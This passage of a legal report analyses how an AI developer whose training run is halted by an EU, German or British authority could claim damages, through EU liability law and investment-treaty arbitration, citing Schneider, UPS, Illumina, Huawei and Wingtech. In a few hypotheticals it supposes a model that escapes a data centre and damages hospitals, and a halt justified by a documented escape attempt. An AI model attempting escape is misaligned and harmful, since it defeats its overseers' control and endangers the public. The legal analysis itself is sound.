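The failure of the 2018 nuclear law suggests that such a scheme should tell developers in advance exactly what they must do to qualify, for example which tests a model has to pass and how hard a developer must try to rent out its computers. Because the money would go to individual companies, the government should also obtain a binding answer from the Commission on whether the payments count as state aid. If the Commission had ordered a similar halt itself, it would be deciding whether Germany could pay for a kind of loss that the EU does not compensate.

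## Damages when a halt was unlawful

A developer that gets a halt annulled can receive money only if it also claims damages, either in the same action or later. It must prove more than that the halt was illegal. Several companies have shown in the EU courts in Luxembourg that the Commission seriously broke the law, but recovered little or nothing because the judges did not accept that the breach had caused their losses.

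### When the EU has to pay

Article 340 TFEU requires the EU to compensate for damage its institutions cause. According to Agence Europe's *Restructuring of Banca Tercas*, a claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives individuals rights, actual damage, and that the breach caused the damage. Since *FIAMM* makes compensation for a lawful halt unlikely, the developer will need to meet all three conditions.

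The Court of Justice held in *Bergaderm* (C-352/98 P, 2000) that an institution with discretion commits a serious breach only if it manifestly and gravely exceeds the limits of that discretion. If it has little or no discretion, an ordinary breach may be enough. Bergaderm, a French company, sold a sun oil containing molecules that scientists suspected of causing cancer. In 1995 the Commission strictly limited these molecules in sun products. The company went into liquidation, sued and lost.

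A halted developer's prospects therefore depend on why the judges annulled the halt:

| Reason for annulment | Serious breach? | Main obstacle to payment |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act gives no power to stop training | Doubtful while the Act's meaning is disputed | The Commission can call its mistake excusable |
| No hearing | Probably, if the duty to hear the developer was clear | The Commission might have ordered the same halt after a hearing |
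| Inadequate reasons | Not on this ground alone | A badly explained halt may still have been justified |
| Disproportionate | Only if the error was manifest and grave | The Commission has wide discretion in assessing risks |

The developer's best argument for annulment, that the Act exempts training, may thus be a poor basis for damages. In *British Telecommunications* (C-392/93, 1996), the Court of Justice held that the United Kingdom did not have to pay for misreading an unclear directive in good faith. The Commission could defend its reading of the research exemption in the same way. But if the Court rejected that reading and the Commission then ordered another halt based on it, the new halt would almost certainly be a serious breach.

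The Commission might also argue that rules on who holds which power do not protect individuals. The Court accepted this in *Vreugdenhil* (C-282/90, 1992) for the division of powers between EU institutions. The developer should therefore rely on the research exemption itself and on its freedom to conduct a business, which protect companies more directly.

### Why serious breaches rarely lead to payment

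In October 2001 the Commission prohibited the French electrical-equipment maker Schneider Electric from taking over its competitor Legrand, whose shares Schneider had already bought. A year later EU judges annulled the prohibition because the Commission had not clearly told Schneider about one of its objections. Schneider had meanwhile agreed to sell Legrand. It could still have withdrawn from the sale and finished the reopened merger review, but it went ahead.

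Schneider claimed about €1.66 billion. In 2007 the court of first instance ordered the EU to pay part of the loss on the sale, but in 2009 the Court of Justice overturned most of that ruling (C-440/07 P) because Schneider had chosen to go ahead with the sale. Schneider could recover only what it had spent on taking part in the reopened review, which the Court set at €50,000 in 2010.

The American delivery company UPS did even worse. In January 2013 the Commission blocked its purchase of the Dutch company TNT, relying partly on an economic model whose final version it had not shown to UPS. The judges annulled the decision in 2017, but UPS's competitor FedEx had already bought TNT. UPS sued for €1.742 billion, almost all of it for savings it had expected from the merger.

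UPS finally lost its claim for damages in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2023). The General Court had accepted that the Commission committed a serious breach by withholding its econometric model, but held that UPS's own decision to give up the purchase broke the causal link between the breach and UPS's losses. UPS had announced that decision on 14 January 2013, after learning that the Commission intended to prohibit the deal but 16 days before the Commission did so, and it never made a new offer. UPS objected that it had no legal way to complete a prohibited merger, but the Court of Justice would not reopen the finding of fact.

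If a halted developer cancels the project on day 3 of the halt, the Commission will attribute the remaining losses to that choice. The developer should therefore avoid announcing that it has abandoned the training run, keep the saved weights and the team, tell the Commission that it intends to resume, and restart when the halt ends.

The developer's contracts could also limit what it can recover. UPS had promised TNT €200 million if their merger did not go through, and it could not recover this payment from the Commission because the two companies had freely divided the risk of a prohibition between them. The Court of Justice limited this reasoning to that clause, so the ruling should not prevent the developer from claiming ordinary data-centre rent. But the Commission could cite it if the developer had promised its landlord a fixed sum in case an authority stopped the run.

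Causation also decided a more recent case. The Commission had wrongly treated a rescue of the Italian bank Tercas as unlawful state aid, and the bank that absorbed Tercas claimed €203.3 million. *BdM Banca shouldn’t get compensation over defeated state aid case* (MLex, 2026) reports that in September the Court of Justice found a sufficiently serious breach but no direct causal link. *Banca Tercas suffered serious breach in state-aid probe, EU court says* (Ferrari, 2026) reports that the claimant had not proved that the Commission's decision was the decisive cause of its losses.

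Some claimants do win damages, as dairy farmers did in *Mulder* (C-104/89 and C-37/90, 1992). They had stopped selling milk for some years in return for an EU payment, and new EU rules then left them without the quota they needed to start again. The Court of Justice held the EU liable for their lost earnings, less what they had earned or could have earned from other work. Like a halted developer, the farmers could not resume production, but their past milk sales gave the judges a basis for calculating the loss.

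The judges have also recently made some claims easier to prove. *Frontex before the EU Courts* (Kunst, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Court of Justice sent two cases against Frontex, the EU's border agency, back to the General Court because of errors about causation and the burden of proof. The *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) describes a similar ruling about a confidential report by the EU's anti-fraud office that reached the press. The person harmed does not have to prove that the leak came from the Commission, which is better placed to find the source. This could help a developer whose test results leaked during the halt, but it would not help much with proving the cost of the halt itself, because the developer holds most of that evidence.

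### Illumina and Grail

The American gene-sequencing company Illumina won its case against the European Commission after it had already lost Grail, the company it was fighting to keep. Illumina bought Grail, which develops a blood test for cancer, in 2021, while the Commission was still reviewing the deal at the request of the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. The Commission blocked the deal in September 2022. Illumina spun Grail off as a separate company in June 2024, losing billions of dollars on its investment, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024).

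On 3 September 2024, about ten weeks after Illumina and Grail separated, the Court of Justice held that the Commission had never had jurisdiction over the deal. The ruling removed the basis for a €432 million fine, but by then Illumina owned only 14.5% of Grail (Illumina, 2024). The Commission then withdrew several of its later decisions in the case, but this could not undo the separation (EU Reporter, *Commission withdraws several decisions in the Illumina/GRAIL case*).

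Illumina and Grail first tried to recover their legal costs, together seeking tens of millions of euros in October 2025 (Crofts, 2025, *Illumina, Grail seek to recoup litigation costs over EU merger fight*). Grail then sued for damages on 1 April 2026. It wants €33 million plus interest for "actual and certain damage" (MLex, 2026, *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal*). The case should show whether judges regard a clear lack of jurisdiction as a breach that entitles a company to damages.

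Illumina lost far more, but its quarterly report for the period to June (Illumina, 2026) lists only shareholder lawsuits over Grail, and no damages claim against the Commission. If it sued, it would have to address a second possible cause of its loss. The FTC's *Statement Regarding Illumina’s Decision to Divest Grail* says the company announced the separation after an American appeals court had supported the US competition authority's case against the deal. The Commission could argue that Illumina would have had to give up Grail anyway. A halted developer would face the same difficulty if late chip deliveries or an American order would have delayed its run in any case.

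### Suing a German authority

Member states must also pay damages for breaches of EU law. The Court of Justice established this in *Francovich* (C-6/90 and C-9/90, 1991), after Italy had failed to guarantee the unpaid wages of workers whose employers became insolvent. In *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (C-46/93 and C-48/93, 1996), it set the conditions that *Bergaderm* later applied to the EU's own institutions. That case concerned a French brewery that had stopped exporting to Germany because its beer did not meet German purity rules, which the Court had already found contrary to EU law.

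The brewery still received nothing, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the ban on calling the product "Bier" was a clear breach but had not caused the loss. The ban on additives had caused the loss, but at the time it was not clear enough that this ban was unlawful. By contrast, the British government paid about £55 million in 2000 to the Spanish fishing companies in *Factortame*, whose claim the Court of Justice had decided in the same judgment.

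A developer halted by a German state (Land) may be able to claim damages under German law, without relying on EU law. In North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, a public-order authority must compensate people harmed by its unlawful orders even if no official was at fault. The developer could therefore claim even if its model had given officials reason to worry, although the statute largely limits compensation for lost profits to ordinary earnings. In a state without such a rule, the developer could rely on a judge-made claim for unlawful interference with property.

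It could also sue for breach of official duty under section 839 of the Civil Code, where damages can cover lost profits in full. But the claim requires fault, and officials are usually not at fault if a panel of judges upheld their order after careful examination, even if a higher court later annulled the order.

A claimant also loses this claim if it carelessly failed to challenge the order. After the nuclear shutdowns of March 2011, E.ON claimed about €380 million and EnBW about €260 million. Regional courts dismissed both claims in 2016 because neither company had challenged the shutdown orders in court at the time. RWE had challenged the order for its Biblis plant and claimed €235 million, but dropped the lawsuit as part of a wider settlement on nuclear waste.

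### Suing a British minister

British courts do not award damages just because a minister acted unlawfully, and *Francovich* claims are no longer available for new events. The developer's main route is section 8 of the Human Rights Act, under which a court may award damages for a violation of a Convention right if they are necessary to give the claimant "just satisfaction". The court must take the Strasbourg court's principles into account. Awards for distress are usually small, but companies can recover proven financial losses.

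In *Infinis* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld damages for an energy company after the regulator Ofgem misread the rules and refused its power stations a subsidy. A1P1 allows only lawful interference with property, so a halt that exceeded the minister's powers would normally also violate the developer's property rights. But in *Breyer* (2015), a case about solar subsidies, the same court protected contracts that companies had already signed but not those they hoped to win. The developer could therefore claim for its idle machines, but probably not for the loss of future customers.

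The developer should include the damages claim in its original lawsuit, since the Human Rights Act normally gives it only a year to sue. The sums claimed can be large. After winning in the Supreme Court, Bank Mellat claimed about $1.6 billion from the British government, which settled in 2019 on confidential terms.

A claimant can also sue for misfeasance in public office, but it must prove bad faith. Under *Three Rivers* (2000), the official must have intended to harm the claimant, known that the act was unlawful and would probably cause harm, or been reckless about both. A minister who misread the Civil Contingencies Act would not be liable, but one who ordered the halt after government lawyers had advised that the minister had no power to do so might be. The creditors of the failed bank BCCI brought *Three Rivers* against the Bank of England and abandoned the case in 2005 after more than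 250 days in court.

### Proving the €240 million

Suppose the General Court annuls the Commission's halt in July 2028, 18 months after it began. The developer has five years to claim damages, counted separately for each day's losses. In the leak case, the claimant sued on 21 December 2020 and could not recover for harm that occurred before 21 December 2015. If the developer waited until 1 February 2032 to sue, it would lose its claim for the 27 days from 5 to 31 January 2027, worth €108 million.

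The next table divides the €240 million into invented but plausible parts. It assumes that the developer could have rented out the idle computers for €1 million a day and given its staff other useful work for half the time.

| Loss over 60 days | Claimed | Provable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | €168 million | €108 million | Leases, accounts and usage logs |
| Staff | €42 million | €21 million | Payroll and project records |
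| Minimum charges for electricity | €18 million | €18 million | Supply contracts and bills |
| Checking and restarting the run | €12 million | €12 million | Engineers' records and invoices |
| Total | €240 million | €159 million | |

The Commission would object that the developer would have paid for the computers and staff even without a halt. The developer therefore has to show that it needed them for 60 extra days to finish the run, or that it had to give up other work afterwards. If it finished other projects early and lost nothing, the cost of the idle machines would not count as a loss.

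The developer would receive the €159 million only if the breach had caused the halt. If the judges annulled the order for lack of a hearing, the Commission would argue that it would have stopped the run anyway. The developer could then claim damages for the lost chance to persuade the Commission not to. If a hearing would have had a 30% chance of leading to inspections instead of a halt, this claim would be worth about €48 million. UPS tried to add such a claim during its case, but the judges rejected it because they regarded it as a separate kind of damage that belonged in the application. The developer should therefore plead both kinds of damage in its application.

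The judges are less certain to accept a claim for a lost opportunity outside public contracts. In July 2026 the General Court awarded damages to Airbus and Marlink because the European Defence Agency had wrongly chosen a competitor's bid for satellite services. The court calculated each company's award by multiplying estimates of the value of the purchases, the company's share of them, its net profit margin and the probability that the companies' joint bid would have won.

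A lost lead over competitors is hard to value by the same method. Airbus was bidding for one defined contract, whereas the developer would have to estimate sales of a model it had not finished. If an earlier release would have had a 40% chance of bringing in €500 million in extra sales at a 20% margin, the loss would be €40 million. With a 10% margin and a 20% chance, it would be €10 million. A start-up that sells its models at a loss has no profit margin to multiply, even if the lead would have been worth a great deal to its investors.

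Eighteen months later, the developer would have better evidence than it had during the halt. It could show when the model came out, how it compared with competitors' models, and which customers had left. But those facts may also hurt its case. If the model sold well despite the delay, the Commission would argue that the developer had kept its lead. If it sold badly, the Commission would argue that the model was never good enough to give the developer a lead. Signed orders that customers cancelled because of the halt would be much more persuasive than a market forecast. Uncertainty about the size of the loss might have helped the developer obtain a suspension, but in a damages case the developer must prove how much it lost.

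## Claims by foreign developers under investment treaties

In investment treaty arbitration, a foreign investor claims damages from a state before a tribunal set up under a treaty between that state and the investor's home country. The tribunal usually has three members, and each side appoints one. Many cases follow the rules of the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). Unlike the Strasbourg court, most tribunals do not require the investor to go through the national courts first.

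### Which owners have a treaty

An owner without a suitable treaty cannot claim, which rules out most American developers. The United States has no treaty with Germany, France or the United Kingdom that lets investors start an arbitration. A 1954 friendship treaty with Germany protects American property, but only the two governments can enforce it, before the International Court of Justice.

The United States once brought such a claim against Italy under a similar treaty. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo ordered a six-month requisition of a factory owned by the American company Raytheon. An Italian official later annulled the requisition, but in *ELSI* (1989) the International Court of Justice found no breach of the treaty, because an act can be unlawful under national law without being arbitrary under international law.

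Nine EU members in central and eastern Europe, including Poland, the Czech Republic and Romania, have treaties with the United States that provide for arbitration. An American owner would therefore be better placed to bring a claim over a halt in Poland than over one in Germany.

Chinese owners have much wider coverage. Every EU member except Ireland has an investment treaty with China, according to *European Legislation and Obligations under Public International Law* (Schreuer, 2026), a legal opinion requested by the law firm that represents Huawei against Sweden. The UK has one too, but the treaties differ in which disputes an investor may take to arbitration. Germany's 2003 treaty allows arbitration of any dispute about an investment, whereas the UK's 1986 treaty allows it only for disputes about the amount of compensation for an expropriation.

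An investor with a narrow treaty may try to widen it through a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises treatment at least as good as investors from other countries receive. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court accepted that such a clause could give an investor the better arbitration rules of another treaty (*An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent*). Tribunals remain divided on this, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different* explains. A Chinese developer halted in England could make the argument, but it might fail.

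Owners from one EU country normally cannot bring arbitration claims against another EU country under an investment treaty. In *Achmea* (C-284/16, 2018), a Dutch insurer had won about €22 million in arbitration against Slovakia, which had restricted profits from health insurance. The Court of Justice held that the arbitration clause in the Dutch–Slovak treaty was incompatible with EU law, because a tribunal might have to interpret EU law but could not refer questions to the Court. *Komstroy* (C-741/19, 2021) extended this reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. Most member states have since agreed to end their investment treaties with each other.

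Some tribunals still accept such cases. In July 2026 ICSID published an award in which a majority accepted jurisdiction over a claim against Germany by Irish and German wind investors, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors’ 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026). The tribunal then unanimously rejected the claim. Investors who won would still struggle to collect inside the EU, where national courts follow the case law of the EU Court of Justice. The Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award* applied that case law to an award involving four investors from EU countries and one from Switzerland, and found that the conditions for annulment were met for only part of the award.

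Canadian owners cannot yet bring claims before the permanent investment tribunal planned under the EU–Canada trade agreement. The agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, but the tribunal cannot start work until every EU member state has ratified the agreement, and about ten had not done so by 2025.

| Owner's country | Halt in Germany | Halt in England | Halt in Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
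| United States | No arbitration | No arbitration | Arbitration under a 1990 treaty |
| China | Arbitration on any investment dispute | Only on the amount of compensation for expropriation | Narrow right to arbitration under a 1988 treaty |
| Another EU state | Excluded by *Achmea* | Depends on the member state | Excluded by *Achmea* |

These treaties bind states, and the EU is not a party to the Chinese ones. If the Commission ordered the halt and no national authority helped, a Chinese owner would struggle to find a state to sue. If Germany sealed the data centre to carry out a Commission decision, it could not use the decision as an excuse. Schreuer argues that a member state remains bound by both EU law and its treaty with China when the two conflict. Terminating the treaty would not quickly end the state's obligations, because such treaties typically protect existing investments for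 years afterwards.

### Borrowing another country's treaty

An American group could hold its German subsidiary through a company in a country whose treaty with Germany provides for arbitration. Tribunals accept this if the group does it early enough. In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), an American oil group had moved its Venezuelan business under a Dutch company. The tribunal let it claim over later nationalisations, but not over disputes that predated the move.

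Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain cigarette packets. In February 2011 the tobacco group Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to its Hong Kong company, and then sued Australia under its investment treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse, because the dispute had been foreseeable when the group reorganised.

The general debate about halting AI would probably not make a dispute foreseeable, since tribunals look for a specific measure that is very likely to come. A letter from the authority to an AI developer about its training run almost certainly would. The holding company would also have to be outside the EU, so the Irish subsidiary that could help an American developer claim rights under Germany's Basic Law would not help with a treaty claim. Some treaties also let the state refuse protection to a company that does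 no real business where it is registered.

### What the owner would have to prove

As under the ECHR, a state must normally pay for an expropriation, and it can expropriate an investment without taking title to it. A measure counts as indirect expropriation only if it destroys the investment's value or the owner's control over it, which a short halt would almost certainly not do.

A temporary ban can breach an investment treaty even if it is not an expropriation. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), an American company wanted to bring toxic waste from Canada to its plant in Ohio, but Canada closed the border to such exports for about 16 months. The tribunal held that the closure was not an expropriation because it only delayed the business. But it found that Canada had discriminated against the company and treated it unfairly, since officials had wanted to protect Canadian competitors. It later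 awarded the company about C$6 million. By contrast, in *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000), a tribunal found an expropriation after a state-owned company had seized two hotels and held them for nearly a year.

For a 60-day halt, the owner would therefore rely mainly on fair and equitable treatment. This standard forbids arbitrary or discriminatory conduct and serious procedural unfairness, and gives some protection to expectations that the state created. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* (investor–state dispute settlement) suggests that the standard could matter particularly if a state restricts AI without giving public reasons. The paper adds that an owner could complain of unequal treatment if the authorities examined foreign developers more strictly than domestic ones.

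### Three defences

A state can first argue that it was using its police powers, meaning its ordinary power to protect the public. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco group challenged rules that required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet and allowed only one variant per brand. The tribunal dismissed the whole claim, though one arbitrator disagreed about the second rule. It held that reasonable measures taken in good faith to protect health were not an expropriation, and that Uruguay did not have to prove what each measure achieved on its own.

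Germany would cite this award to defend a halt. But Uruguay's rules applied to every cigarette company and rested on international evidence about smoking, whereas the example order stops one company because of a disputed risk. The defence would therefore depend on the authority's evidence about the company's model, as it would in a German court.

Some treaties also contain an essential-security clause. In 2011, India cancelled a contract that had given the company Devas the use of satellite frequencies. Devas's Mauritian shareholders claimed under one treaty and Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, under another, and India relied on the security clause in each. As White & Case recount, the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal rejected the security defence altogether. The *Devas* tribunal accepted that security accounted for 60% of the decision and reduced the damages accordingly.

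The tribunals probably differed partly because of the treaties' wording. The Mauritian treaty protected action "directed to" essential security, while the German one covered restrictions only "to the extent necessary". Both cases concerned the same decision by the Indian government, and India lost money in both.

European governments could seldom use this defence against a Chinese owner. Schreuer found that Finland's treaty with China is the only one between an EU member and China with a clause that provides it. That clause applies only in war, armed conflict or another "emergency in international relations". If a model escaped from a data centre in Helsinki and damaged Finnish hospitals, the clause might not apply unless the model also caused a crisis with another country.

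If the treaty has no exception clause, the state can still plead necessity under customary international law. It must show that breaking the treaty was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and that it did not substantially contribute to the situation. This is stricter than the necessity step of the proportionality test. The plea fails if inspectors or a network cut-off could also have removed the danger, even if those measures would have been more expensive or less convenient.

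Argentina's cases show how unpredictable the defence can be. During its economic collapse in 2001 and 2002, the government stopped gas companies from charging tariffs linked to the dollar. American investors sued under the same treaty. In *CMS* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded $133 million. In *LG&E* (2006), another tribunal excused Argentina for about 17 months of the crisis, even though the two tribunals shared an arbitrator. Two more tribunals, in *Enron* and *Sempra*, rejected the plea, as the *CMS* tribunal had, but ICSID committees annulled both awards in 2010.

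*Huawei Strikes Back* (Du 2022) reports that tribunals had examined at least 16 security-related cases, ten of them involving Argentina. A halted developer would therefore argue largely from precedents about Argentina's financial crisis, and tribunals do not have to follow each other's decisions.

### Huawei and Sweden

Of the technology-security claims against European states, the one brought by Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, is furthest along. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred bidders for 5G frequencies from installing central equipment made by Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese company. Bidders also had to remove any such equipment already in the relevant networks by 1 January 2025.

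Huawei first went to the Swedish courts. According to Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022), a Stockholm court suspended the decision on 9 November 2020, but the appeal court ended the suspension 37 days later and the auction took place in January. Network operators then signed contracts with Huawei's competitors. Huawei lost its main case in 2021 and its appeal in 2022.

On 7 January 2022 Huawei started an ICSID arbitration under China's 1982 treaty with Sweden. It alleges discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation, and initially estimated its lost revenue for 2021 to 2025 at 5.2 billion kronor (about €520 million). Huawei says in its request that the full loss will be much larger because the restrictions last 25 years. The treaty contains no express duty to treat Chinese companies as well as Swedish ones, so Huawei tries to import that duty from Sweden's treaty with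 Hong Kong through the most-favoured-nation clause.

Sweden asked the tribunal to decide its objections before the main case, but the tribunal refused in 2023 because they overlapped too much with the merits (Law360, *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim*, 2023). The hearing ended in London on 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) then allowed each side up to 135,000 words of further argument, with the last submissions on costs due in June 2025. White & Case still described the case as under way in 2026, more than four years after it began.

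Du expects Huawei to have difficulty winning. If Huawei loses, a halted developer could still distinguish its case from Huawei's, as it could from LetterOne's, because engineers can test a model. If Huawei wins, the award would be the best precedent yet for a foreign developer that a European authority had singled out on security grounds.

### Wingtech and the Netherlands

The Dutch minister's order on the chipmaker Nexperia was closer in length to the example order. It let the government block or reverse the company's decisions. It took effect on 30 September 2025, and the minister suspended it 50 days later, on 19 November. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, gave notice of a dispute under China's treaty with the Netherlands, which requires six months of negotiation before arbitration.

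Wingtech says the intervention caused more than $8 billion in damage, almost four times Nexperia's sales in 2024. Press reports differ on whether Wingtech has started arbitration. The Standard's *Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan damages in new suit against Nexperia* says that it sought arbitration in January 2026, but IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026) reported on 11 May that Wingtech still intended to start proceedings. The 8 billion yuan in The Standard's headline is the amount Wingtech is seeking in a separate lawsuit against Nexperia in a Chinese court.

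Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* argues that the order was probably not an expropriation, since the minister had not yet used it to block any particular decision. It considers a claim for unfair treatment more plausible, because the minister used a law meant for war and similar emergencies to prevent an emergency that had not yet occurred. But it notes that a breach of national law is not enough, and that some tribunals require blatant disregard for the law or bad faith. The treaty has no security clause, so the Netherlands would have to argue necessity and explain why no milder measure would have worked.

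Wingtech also has a problem with causation, because the Netherlands can argue that most of the loss came from a Dutch court. The court imposed its own measures on Nexperia in October 2025, in a case brought by some of the company's executives, and those measures continued after the minister suspended his order. In November 2026 the court added new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Tribunals rarely hold a state liable for its judges' decisions unless the proceedings were seriously unfair. Lawyers quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* consider full compensation unlikely.

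### The pandemic claims that did not come

The wave of treaty claims over lockdowns that several law firms predicted in 2020 never arrived. The publicly known cases that are mainly about pandemic measures appear to number no more than a handful, though there is no exact count because some claims stay confidential and others mention the pandemic as only one of several causes. In the best-known case, the French airport companies ADP and Vinci sued Chile in 2021. They complained that Chile had refused to adjust their concession for Santiago airport after passenger numbers collapsed, but did not directly challenge a closure order.

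The small number of claims suggests that foreign owners saw little chance of winning claims against short restrictions that applied to everyone. It is weaker evidence about orders against a single company, the kind of measure Huawei and Wingtech are challenging.

### Slow damages and the fear of a claim

A developer could not use arbitration to restart a halted training run. The six-month negotiation period in the German and Dutch treaties with China is three times as long as the example halt, and choosing the arbitrators takes further months. Tribunals can order temporary measures, but they mostly do so to protect the arbitration itself, such as by ordering a state not to prosecute witnesses. In one exception, in 2014, an emergency arbitrator in Stockholm ordered Moldova to hold off on forcing an investor to sell its shares in a bank. ICSID has no emergency arbitrators, however, and a tribunal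 would be very reluctant to lift the halt on a model that a government considered dangerous.

The prospect of a treaty claim might still influence an authority before it acts. New Zealand delayed its law on plain cigarette packets until 2016, after Australia had defeated Philip Morris's treaty claim against a similar law. Hamburg relaxed environmental conditions for a coal-fired power station as part of settling an arbitration brought by the station's Swedish owner, Vattenfall. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott, two Canadian law professors, interviewed officials in Ontario and found that ministries checked proposed rules for the risk of treaty claims.

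Other evidence suggests that the risk of treaty claims does not deter states from regulating. Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics compared health, safety and environmental regulation across countries and found no sign that exposure to such claims had reduced it. According to White & Case, Huawei threatened arbitration against most of the states that restricted it. Poland still imposed restrictions on Huawei in 2025, when the company's case against Sweden had already been running for three years.

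Governments seem to worry more about retaliation than about treaty claims. China stopped exports of Nexperia's chips soon after the Dutch order, which hurt European carmakers. The minister suspended the order before the arbitration had begun, once he had received assurances that the restrictions would end. In June 2026 Germany and Spain opposed an EU-wide ban on Huawei and ZTE, warning of Chinese retaliation and higher costs for AI infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear*. A treaty claim probably has most effect on a government that doubts its own measure. A possible award five years later is unlikely to deter a minister who believes that a model may kill people.

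### An American owner and a Chinese owner

If the developer in the example order belongs to an American group, it cannot start arbitration over a halt in Germany or England unless it reorganised in time. It could ask the US government to take up its case, but *ELSI* suggests this would be slow and uncertain, and the government might prefer to threaten tariffs.

If the same run were in Poland, the group would have a claim. Poland would also have a defence, because American treaties usually exempt measures necessary for public order or essential security. Germany would lack that defence against a Chinese owner. If the group proved a loss of €159 million, the figure used for the Luxembourg damages claim, a tribunal that followed *Devas* and attributed 60% of the halt to security would award the remaining 40%, about €64 million. If the tribunal followed *Deutsche Telekom* and rejected the defence,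 the group could recover the full amount.

A Chinese group could bring a claim directly against Germany. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Huawei and ISDS* (2020) concluded that Huawei would clearly count as an investor under the China–Germany treaty. A Chinese AI company with a German subsidiary should also count. Its expropriation claim over a 60-day pause would almost certainly fail, but its claim for unfair treatment would have a reasonable chance if the authority had given no reasons, refused to hear the subsidiary, or let an American competitor continue a similar run in Germany. The authority could say that Chinese law might force the company to hand the model to the Chinese government, but the order gave a different reason, which concerned the model's escape.

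Germany would probably win if it had a documented escape attempt and had treated comparable runs alike. A recent award under the same treaty suggests that the tribunal would leave Germany some room for judgement. In that case, a German investor claimed €90 million after China evicted it from state-owned land and demolished its buildings. The tribunal rejected the claim, writing that it was not a "municipal zoning" authority (Law360, *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor’s 90M Euro Claim Against China*, 2026).

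If the halt began on 5 January 2027 and the group gave notice that day, it could start the arbitration in July. At the pace of Huawei's case, the hearing would be in mid-2030 and the award would not come before late 2031. The group should still send its notice during the first week. The notice costs little, starts the six-month wait, and gives the German government a reason to check whether the Land has evidence for its order before the Land renews it.
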